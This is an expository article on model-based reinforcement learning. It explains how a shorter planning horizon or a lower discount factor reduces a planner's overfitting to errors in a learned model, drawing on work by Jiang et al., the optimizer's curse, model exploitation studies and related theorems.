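# Planning horizon and discount factor as regularizers when planning with an inaccurate model

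## Planning with a model learned from data

In machine learning, a regularizer is any constraint that keeps a learning procedure from fitting the noise in its data. The planning horizon, or how far ahead an agent looks when it chooses an action, can act as a regularizer. So can the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards and so indirectly sets the horizon. When an agent plans with a model of its environment learned from limited experience, it often earns more reward in the real environment if it looks less far ahead than its task specifies. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this as a form of overfitting.

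The effect is puzzling because it occurs even when the planner has unlimited computing time. The planner finds the best plan in its model for the full horizon, yet that plan can do worse in the real environment than the model's best plan for a shorter horizon, even though both are judged over the full horizon. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) write that the best way to use a learned model can be "to exploit it incompletely", which they concede looks counterintuitive.

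### Markov decision processes and the effective horizon

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action, a number between 0 and some maximum R_max. In a stock-keeping problem, for example, the state might be the number of units in the warehouse, the action the size of the next order, and the reward the day's sales less the costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

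A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value function gives the total reward that an agent following π can expect from each starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s; π, M, γ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here M is the MDP, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the random outcomes in M. The value of a state also equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Planning algorithms such as value iteration apply this recursion repeatedly, taking the best action in each state, until the values converge. If there are finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy, meaning one that is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state.

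The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. A discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. The effective horizon is also the expected length of a simulated run that stops after each step with probability 1−γ, an interpretation used in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) uses a stricter measure, the ε-horizon, which is the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε. If ε is 1% of the largest possible value, the ε-horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan use a term closely related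 to "effective horizon" for a different quantity, a number of look-ahead steps, as Lefebvre and Durand (2024) point out in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*.

### The task's discount and the planner's discount

A discount factor can enter a problem in two places. The evaluation discount, γ_eval, is part of how the task measures a policy's quality, and the designer of the planner cannot change it. The planning discount, γ, is a setting of the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues call γ the guidance discount factor, and their whole analysis depends on treating it as separate from γ_eval and allowing it to be lower.

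Changing the planning discount can change what the agent does. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give a small example with one decision. Going left earns a reward of 1 immediately, and going right earns a reward of 2 after five steps. If the choice is made only once, the two options have equal value when 2γ⁵ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.87. A planner with γ = 0.8 therefore goes left, and one with γ = 0.9 goes right. Naik and colleagues conclude that for algorithms that act greedily on discounted values, the discount is more than a tuning parameter because it changes the problem the algorithm solves.

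Ideally, the task would determine the discount factor, according to the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a discount below 1, even when the objective includes no discounting. A published discount factor may therefore reflect the designers' objective or a setting that made training work, and it is often hard to tell which.

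### Counting transitions and trusting the counts

An agent rarely has the true T and R. In the simplest case it estimates them by counting. If it has tried action a in state s a total of N times, and landed in s′ on some of those occasions, its estimate is

T̂(s, a, s′) = (number of times a in s led to s′) / N

and its estimate of the reward is the average of the rewards it received there. Together these estimates form the learned model M̂, the model under which the observed data are most likely. Where the agent has no data for some state and action, somebody has to choose a default. Jiang and colleagues, whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1, filled such gaps with a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of every next state.

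Transition probabilities estimated from few samples are imprecise. Suppose an action leads to a particular state with true probability 0.1, and the agent has tried it five times. There is a 0.59 probability that the agent has never seen that outcome, in which case the model assigns it probability zero. The agent has seen it at least twice with probability 0.08, which makes the estimate 0.4 or more. An MDP with ten states and two actions has twenty such distributions to estimate, so a few large errors are almost certain.

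Certainty-equivalence planning ignores errors in M̂. The planner computes the policy that is optimal in M̂, and the agent follows it in the real environment. The agent behaves as it would "if it were certain that" the model and the environment were the same (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025, *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*). *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) calls this method the "plug-in approach" and describes it as arguably the most natural one.

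Certainty equivalence is also a good method when data are plentiful. In the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the optimum grows roughly as |S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the task's discount. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that certainty equivalence matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the tolerated probability of failure is small. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also presents it as nearly optimal for MDPs small enough to write out as a table.

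Because of the cube in that expression, though, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of transitions required by 1,000 for the same ε. (Values also become ten times larger, so the factor is only 10 for the same relative precision.) With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 on values of up to 100, the expression gives twenty million transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Jiang and colleagues gave their planners between 50 and 500, too few for the guarantee of optimality to be much use.

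### Planning loss

What a policy looks like inside M̂ is of no interest in the end. Planning loss measures how much value the agent gives up in the true environment. Let π∗ be the optimal policy in M under γ_eval, and let π̂ be the policy that the planner returns, which is optimal in M̂ under γ. Then

planning loss = max over s of [ V(s; π∗, M, γ_eval) − V(s; π̂, M, γ_eval) ]

Both terms use the true environment and the task's own discount. The learned model and the planning discount affect the loss only through π̂. The maximum gives the loss at the worst starting state, which is useful for proving theorems, but Jiang and colleagues average over states in their experiments. If M̂ = M and γ = γ_eval, the loss is zero.

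For a given M̂, the best planning discount is the γ between 0 and γ_eval that minimizes the loss. *POMRL* (2022) calls the corresponding effective horizon the optimal effective planning horizon. Surprisingly, it can be shorter than the horizon of the task.

### Ways to shorten a horizon

Lowering the planning discount factor has the cleanest theory of the methods. It gives rewards gradually less weight the later they arrive, while the planner still considers futures of any length.

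Another method is to cut off the search at a fixed depth H. UCT, a tree-search algorithm that samples many possible futures from the current state, needs such a limit. Jiang and colleagues note that users commonly set it to 1/(1−γ), and they therefore treat discount and depth as interchangeable. This works as long as the planner assigns zero value to everything beyond the cutoff. Many recent planners instead add an estimate of the value of the last state they reach. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026), a learned model for simulated control tasks, scores sequences of only six actions, but it uses a discount of 0.99 and adds a learned value at the end. Since 0.99⁶ is about 0.94, if rewards were constant, the six simulated steps would contribute about 6% of the score and the learned value would contribute the rest. The short search therefore doesn't reduce the weight on distant rewards, because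 the planner uses the learned value to estimate them instead of simulating them.

The length of simulated rollouts is another separate setting, used when the agent runs its policy inside the model and trains on the results. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which starts many short rollouts from states the agent visited in the real environment, instead of running a few long ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practical versions often use 5 to 20 synthetic transitions for each real one, with the real ones helping to counter the model's bias.

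An agent can train on short rollouts and still learn a policy that accounts for distant rewards. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) has a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, but its imagined trajectories end at 16. A critic network learns to estimate the rewards that come later. DreamerV3 does no look-ahead search when it acts, so search depth does not apply to it. Evidence that shorter rollouts help such an agent is therefore not necessarily evidence for a lower discount factor.

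### Where the inaccuracy comes from

One source of error is too little data, as in the counting example. This error shrinks as the agent gathers more experience. It can arise even when the designers have a perfect simulator, because a tree search that draws only a few samples from each state is in effect planning with a rough local model.

A model may also be wrong because no setting of its parameters could make it right. A planner may group states that differ in important ways, or a neural network may lack the capacity to represent a collision. More data will not remove this kind of error, which Jiang and colleagues call approximation error to distinguish it from estimation error, which more data can reduce. They credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss from approximation error, and claim to be the first to show the same for estimation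 error. Their stronger results, which relate the best discount factor to the size of the dataset, depend on sampling statistics and do not apply unchanged to a model of the wrong form.

Either kind of error can build up over a simulation, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a model can be accurate one step at a time and still fail over a long run. A planner that searches for high scores in such a model may also choose actions that score well only because of the model's errors.

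Even with a perfect model, the value function can be wrong if the agent learns it approximately instead of computing it, and this kind of error favors deeper search. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses a planner that looks H steps ahead in a learned model and then relies on a learned value function. Compared with acting on the learned values directly, looking ahead shrinks the effect of the value error by a factor of at least γ^(H−1), but it exposes the plan to the model's error. Looking ahead therefore helps when the value function is less accurate than the model, so knowing only that an agent's knowledge is inaccurate is not enough to decide whether it should search less deeply.

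### Short horizons as a way to save time

The older view of short horizons considers only the computation they save. The algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng uses an exact simulator to build a tree of possible futures from the current state. Its running time does not depend on the number of states in the MDP, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With two actions and three sampled outcomes for each, every node has six children, so a tree of depth 5 has 7,776 leaves and one of depth 10 has more than 60 million. Kearns and colleagues show that some exponential dependence is unavoidable without further assumptions. Stopping at the ε-horizon loses at most ε in discounted reward. Cutting the depth further saves time but lowers the quality of the plan. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari bound this loss for accurate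 models using properties of the rewards and transitions.

This view is correct when the model is exact, and a short calculation shows why. Let π_γ be the policy that is optimal in the true environment under the planning discount γ. For any starting state, the value that the agent loses is

[ V(π∗) − V(π_γ) ] + [ V(π_γ) − V(π̂) ]

with every value taken in M under γ_eval. Lefebvre and Durand, who split the loss in this way, call the two parts bias and variance. The first bracket is never negative, because π∗ is the best policy there is, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. If the model is exact, π̂ and π_γ are the same policy and the second bracket vanishes. A lower discount may then do equally well, but it can never do better. With a model estimated from data the second bracket remains, and its size depends on γ too.

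## How a planner comes to rely on its model's errors

The second part of the loss, V(π_γ) − V(π̂), arises because the planner ranks policies by their values in the learned model, and each of these values is the true value plus an error. A policy can therefore rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and the planner has no way to distinguish the two cases. The more policies it compares, the more likely it is that some bad policy is overestimated enough to rank first.

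### Choosing the highest of many estimates

Suppose an agent has one well-understood plan, which is worth 1.5 and which the model values correctly. It also has n poorly understood plans, all worth 0. The model's estimate for each of these has an independent random error drawn from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single estimate of this kind exceeds 1.5 with a probability of only 6.7%. The probability that at least one of n estimates does, so that the planner picks a worthless plan, is

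P(bad choice) = 1 − Φ(1.5)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 0.933ⁿ

where Φ(1.5) is the probability that a standard normal number is below 1.5. With 10 noisy plans, the planner makes a bad choice about half the time. With 100, it does so about 99.9% of the time.

The planner cannot detect this problem from its own estimates. With 10 noisy plans, the selected plan has an estimated value of 1.75 on average and a true value of 0.75. With 100, the average estimate rises to 2.5 while the true value falls almost to 0. An agent that ignored the noisy plans would get 1.5.

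A longer horizon gives the planner more candidate plans to choose from. With two actions available at each step, there are 2^H action sequences of length H, or 8 for three steps, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. If each sequence were a separate noisy plan, the probability of a bad choice would rise from 42% at three steps to 99.99% at seven.

More data counteracts this. Four times as many samples halve the standard deviation of the errors, and the planner then chooses a worthless plan only if that plan's error exceeds three standard deviations. With 100 noisy plans, the probability of a bad choice drops from 99.9% to 12.6%. It reaches one half at 512 noisy plans, the number of possible plans over nine steps with two actions each.

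The example exaggerates the problem because the errors of real plans are correlated. Two action sequences that differ only in their last step depend on the same estimates for every earlier step. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, all 1,024 sequences of ten steps draw on the same twenty estimated distributions. If the errors of any two noisy plans have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of a bad choice among 100 of them is about 64% instead of 99.9%. Correlation helps less when a whole group of plans benefits from the same error. If the model has a gap where there is a wall, it overestimates the value of every route through the gap, and the planner makes a bad choice if it selects any of them.

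### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in management decisions. A decision maker estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the chosen alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the alternative with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

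estimate(a) − value(a) ≥ estimate(a) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero, since b is the same alternative whatever the noise and its estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment with a is therefore zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent for the proof to hold, though correlation between them affects the size of the disappointment.

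Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations of the average disappointment when alternatives have equal value and independent normal errors. It is 0.85 standard deviations with three alternatives and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. For three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. At that spacing, the decision maker still picks the best alternative 73% of the time.

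The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If all alternatives are equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes them, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if it turns out worse than estimated. In the example with the worthless plans, the harm came from unequal uncertainty, because the model's estimate was exact for one plan and only rough for the others. Learned models are usually uneven in this way, since the agent has visited some states far more often than others. A planner that treats all estimates as equally reliable will tend to favor plans that pass through rarely visited states, where the largest overestimates are.

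Gelman's example is a decision tree, in which an analyst takes the best estimated option at each decision and then averages over the chance events that lead there. Value iteration alternates between maximizing and averaging in the same way. Overestimation of the last decision's value carries into the estimates that the planner compares one step earlier, so the error can grow with planning depth.

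Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the planner in the example had a prior for the noisy plans with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner would halve their estimates, so a noisy plan would need an original estimate above 3 to beat the well-understood plan. With 100 noisy plans, this reduces the probability of a bad choice to 12.6%, as much as quadrupling the data would. Ben-Haim notes that it is difficult to know where to get the probability distributions.

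### Model bias, model exploitation and planner overfitting

Reinforcement learning researchers have used several names for this problem, which emphasize different parts of it. The oldest is "model bias". Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use it in *PILCO* for the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough, and cite three papers from 1997 on the subject. Many models can fit a small dataset, and a method that picks one of them will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, but with full confidence. PILCO instead averages over the plausible models, and it learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. This "bias" is unrelated to the bias term in Lefebvre and Durand's split of the planning loss.

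"Model bias" means trusting the model too much, and "model exploitation" adds that the planner's search finds the model's errors. The best-known example is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulation to survive as long as possible. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber called the model "exploitable" and made it harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which controls how random its predictions are.

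At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a random policy's 210. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The result at 0.1 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems, because the simulated monsters fail to shoot no matter what the player does. Nearly any policy therefore gets an almost perfect score, and the controller has nothing to learn. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the controller's own movements triggered the error.

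Planning that takes advantage of a model's errors is now usually called model exploitation. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, credit the term to Ha and Schmidhuber, among others. They illustrate it with a maze in which a simulated agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment.

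Arumugam and colleagues introduced "planner overfitting" to connect the problem with supervised learning. There, a larger class of hypotheses first improves performance on new data, but eventually makes it worse, because the best fit to the training data increasingly reflects noise. In planning, the set of policies that the planner considers has the role of the hypothesis class. For any such set Π, Arumugam and colleagues prove that

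value lost ≤ (value lost by restricting the choice to Π) + 2 × (largest error in the value of any policy in Π)

Adding policies to Π can only reduce the first term, because a new policy may be better than all the old ones, and can only increase the second, because the model may be more wrong about a new policy. The two terms give an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) makes the same connection in optimization theory, relating the optimizer's curse to overfitting.

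### Longer searches in latent world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit current latent world models, which predict a compact numerical description of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The agent receives a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is as close to the goal as possible. Tian and colleagues compare this search to the way adversarial examples arise in image recognition, where an optimizer adjusts an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, even though the result may look nothing like one.

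Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works in rounds:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and calculate its predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Fit the distribution to these 30 sequences and start the next round.

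After 30 rounds the planner has scored 9,000 sequences, and it returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan. Each plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one state per block. Tian and colleagues ran each round's plan in the simulator, always from the same starting state. Most evaluations let the agent replan along the way and report only whether it succeeds in the end.

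The effect was largest on a task called Wall, in which the agent has to go through a door between two rooms, with a world model called DINO-WM. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which is calculated from the state the agent reached in the simulator, rose after round 11. With another model, LeWM, the success rate fell only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

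Tian and colleagues also measured the selection effect directly by executing 50 candidates from a single round on Wall. In round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so model error accounted for more than half of the difference CEM was selecting on. This is probably because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows, leaving fewer real differences between them.

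To compare planners, Tian and colleagues counted the problems that a planner solved in at least one round but failed with its final plan. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, adding the world model JEPA-WM and a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The last two columns of the table give the final plan's success rate, first with the standard planner and then with the round-trip check, a correction they propose.

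| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Then lost | Share lost | Standard planner | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
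| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

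The share lost is a harsh measure, because a search that passes through 30 plans may solve a problem briefly by luck. On Cube, CEM solved 152 of 200 problems at some point but never more than about 136 in any one round. Even so, in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the failing plan had a lower cost under the model than the plan that had worked, so more searching would not have corrected those choices.

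Tian and colleagues varied how long the planner searched while keeping the number of actions in each plan the same. Their results are evidence that the planner exploits the model's errors, but not that a shorter horizon helps. Testing that would require varying the search depth.

### Why the model's predictions do not reveal the failures

Tian and colleagues found no score that could reliably identify failing plans so that the planner could reject them. They measured each score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.63.

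The planner has optimized the predicted future to look like success, so working and failing plans both end, according to the model, in a realistic state near the goal. Scores based on the actions were slightly better at telling them apart on Wall, where some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It didn't change the share on Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range and the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

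The failures of CEM with DINO-WM on Wall come from an error in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the position labels show it moving only one. The model therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5% and the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

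The study's most striking result comes from faulty data, and more data with the same fault would not have helped. That result is a poor guide to how much a typical planner loses. But on Cube and Reacher, two other tasks with their own training data, CEM also lost 16% and 47%, respectively, of the problems it had solved.

A planner can also exploit a model whose average error is low. Validation loss is the model's error on data held back from training, which reflect typical actions, while a planner searches for untypical ones. On Wall, the model's validation loss looked normal despite the wrong labels. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues reduced LeWM's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by re-estimating some of its internal statistics, but the share of problems that CEM lost rose from 7% to 10%.

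### The round-trip check

The round-trip check tests whether a plan is consistent with its own predicted future. A small neural network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers what actions would lead from one to the other. The planner compares the answer with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty for any mismatch:

new cost = predicted cost + λ × (average squared mismatch)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The check changes the choice if the penalty on the failing plan exceeds the penalty on the working plan by more than the model's mistaken preference between them. It does not have to recognize a failing plan in isolation, only to make such plans less likely to win.

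Because the world models predict one state for every five actions, the network can't recover each action. Moving left and then right may lead to the same place as moving right and then left. The states before and after the five actions determine only their sum, so Tian and colleagues train the network to infer that. On TwoRoom it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to infer the single actions did no better than always guessing their average. Comparing sums raised the success rate on Wall to 0.76, while comparing single actions, as an earlier method called ACID does, raised it to 0.64.

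That is close to the 0.82 of the model with corrected labels, although the check uses the uncorrected model and adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. The check also did better than the alternatives that Tian and colleagues tried on Wall. Stopping CEM at its best round gave 0.56, tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45, and penalizing plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed gave 0.61. When the agent could replan, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall, where the standard procedure already stops each search after 10 rounds.

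The check improved all seven planners that had lost many problems, five of them statistically significantly. The other six did not improve significantly, and on PushT with JEPA-WM the success rate dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. Searching too long can still hurt, even with the check. Going from 30 rounds to 60 lowered the success rate on Wall from 0.76 to 0.65, which suggests that a planner can overfit the corrected cost too.

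## Why a lower discount factor guards against overfitting

A designer can restrict the planner's choice of policies by lowering the planning discount, without having to list the good policies in advance, which nobody can do. Jiang and colleagues proved that a planner with a very low discount can return only a few different policies, whatever transition probabilities it has learned, and that it can return more as the discount rises. The discount therefore works like the settings that limit flexibility in supervised learning, such as the degree of a polynomial.

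The analogy has four parts:

| Supervised learning | Planning with a learned model |
|---|---|
| Training examples | The sampled transitions behind M̂ |
| The class of hypotheses | The policies that could be optimal under the planning discount |
| Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error | Computing the optimal policy in M̂ |
| The setting that controls the size of the class | The planning discount γ |

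Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with known rewards, computed the optimal policy in M̂ for a range of planning discounts γ, and evaluated each policy under γ_eval = 0.99 in both M̂ and the true environment. The value in M̂, the counterpart of training error, rose steadily with γ. It had to be highest at γ = γ_eval, because there the planner maximizes exactly that value. The value in the true environment, the counterpart of test error, rose and then fell. Its peak moved toward higher discounts as the number of samples of each action in each state increased from 2 to 20.

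The analogy with supervised learning is inexact because lowering the discount factor changes how the planner ranks policies as well as which ones it can return. In supervised learning, a learner restricted to a smaller hypothesis class still picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error. A planner with a lower discount factor γ picks the policy with the highest value in the model under γ, which may not be the policy in its smaller set with the highest value in the model under γ_eval.

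### The number of policies that can be optimal

Let Π(R, γ) be the set of policies that are optimal for at least one transition function, given the rewards R and the discount γ. The rewards must stay fixed because, if they could vary too, the set would contain every policy at every discount. Any policy is optimal under a reward function that rewards only the actions it prescribes.

Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues makes three claims about the size of this set:

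1. At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, provided that no state has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward.
2. If γ ≤ γ′, every policy in Π(R, γ) is also in Π(R, γ′).
3. At some γ below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, provided that the best reward available in some state is lower than the best in another.

For an MDP with ten states and two actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 that exist.

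When γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect its choice. When γ is slightly higher, they can affect only choices between actions with similar immediate rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.3. The value of the next state is then at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, and the planner multiplies it by 0.3, so the future can add at most 0.43 to the value of an action. If one action's immediate reward is more than 0.43 above another's, the planner will never choose the action with the lower reward, however wrong its transition model is. With two actions and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this settles the choice in about a third of all states. At γ = 0.5, the future can add up to 1, which is the largest possible difference in immediate reward, so this argument no longer rules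 out any action.

To prove that the sets are nested, Jiang and colleagues slow the environment down. Let π be optimal for some transition function T under the lower discount γ. They define a new transition function

T′(s, a, s′) = (1 − α)·T(s, a, s′) + α·[1 if s′ = s, otherwise 0]

in which the agent stays where it is with probability α and otherwise moves as before. The right probability is

α = (1 − γ/γ′) / (1 − γ)

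which always lies between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is about 0.909, so the agent spends 11 steps in a state on average before it moves on. While it waits it keeps collecting the same reward, and under the discount of 0.99 the rewards from one stay are worth 10 times a single reward. By the time the agent moves on, the discount has reduced the weight of later rewards by a factor that averages exactly 0.9. One stay in the slow environment is therefore equivalent to one step in the original, except that all rewards are 10 times as large. In general

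V(s; π, T′, γ′) = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ′)] · V(s; π, T, γ)

for every policy and every state. Multiplying all values by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so π is optimal for T′ under γ′ and belongs to the larger set. Any policy that a short-horizon planner might return is thus one that a long-horizon planner would return if it had learned a different model.

The proof of the third claim constructs a transition function that makes an almost arbitrary policy π optimal. Let s∗ be the state that offers the highest reward of all, and let s₋ be a state whose best reward is lower. In these two states π must take the action with the highest immediate reward, but in the other |S| − 2 states it can take any action. Suppose that, everywhere except in s₋, following π takes the agent to s∗ and any other action takes it to s₋, which it can never leave. A single departure from π can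 gain only immediate reward, but the agent then loses the difference between the two states' best rewards at every later step. The total discounted loss is γ/(1 − γ) times that difference, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so π is optimal once γ is high enough. The required γ need not be very high; if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two best rewards differ by 0.5, any γ above 2/3 is enough.

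Theorem 1 does not establish how quickly the set of policies grows in between. If it jumped from one policy to nearly all of them at some value of γ, the discount factor would be a poor way to control its size. Arumugam and colleagues estimated the growth for random MDPs with ten states and two actions. They drew random transition functions and computed the optimal policy for each, stopping when 5,000 draws in a row had produced no new policy. The number of policies rose gradually, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, which gives about 20 policies at γ = 0.99.

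That is less than a tenth of the 256 that the proof guarantees at this discount for nearly any reward function of this kind. The sampling missed the others because it almost never produces transition functions like the one in the proof, where a single wrong action traps the agent forever. A guarantee has to cover every possible error, so it depends on the full set. But a model estimated from data usually resembles the true environment, so the sampled count is probably a better guide to how many policies the planner is choosing among.

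### From the number of policies to the planning loss

Theorem 2 turns the policy count into an upper limit on the planning loss. It assumes that rewards are known and non-negative and that the transition probabilities come from n independent samples of every action in every state. If the planner uses a discount γ ≤ γ_eval, then with probability at least 1 − δ

planning loss ≤ R_max·(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) )

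where |Π| is the number of policies in Π(R, γ). The first part, the truncation term, is the price of looking less far ahead. It equals R_max times the difference between the task's effective horizon and the planner's, so it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval, and more data does not reduce it. The estimation term, which makes up the rest, is the price of using M̂ instead of M. It shrinks as n grows and rises with γ.

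The proof has five steps:

1. Score the optimal policy π∗ under γ instead of γ_eval. Its value drops by at most the truncation term, since no reward exceeds R_max. Scoring the planner's policy π̂ under γ as well can only lower its value, because rewards are non-negative, so the inequality still holds.
2. Under γ, π∗ is at most as good as π_γ, the policy that is optimal in M for that discount. The remaining loss is therefore at most V(π_γ) − V(π̂), with both values taken in M under γ. Both policies belong to Π(R, γ), because M and M̂ have the same rewards. The difference is then at most twice the largest error that the model makes in valuing any policy in the set.
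3. An error in a policy's value builds up from errors in single steps. It is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, which is the difference between the average value of the sampled next states and the true expected value of the next state.
4. For a given state, action and policy, this average comes from n independent numbers between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the probability that the one-step error exceeds t to 2·exp(−2nt²(1 − γ)²/R_max²).
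5. The limit has to hold for all |S||A||Π| combinations of state, action and policy at once. Giving each combination an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ and solving for t produces the estimation term.

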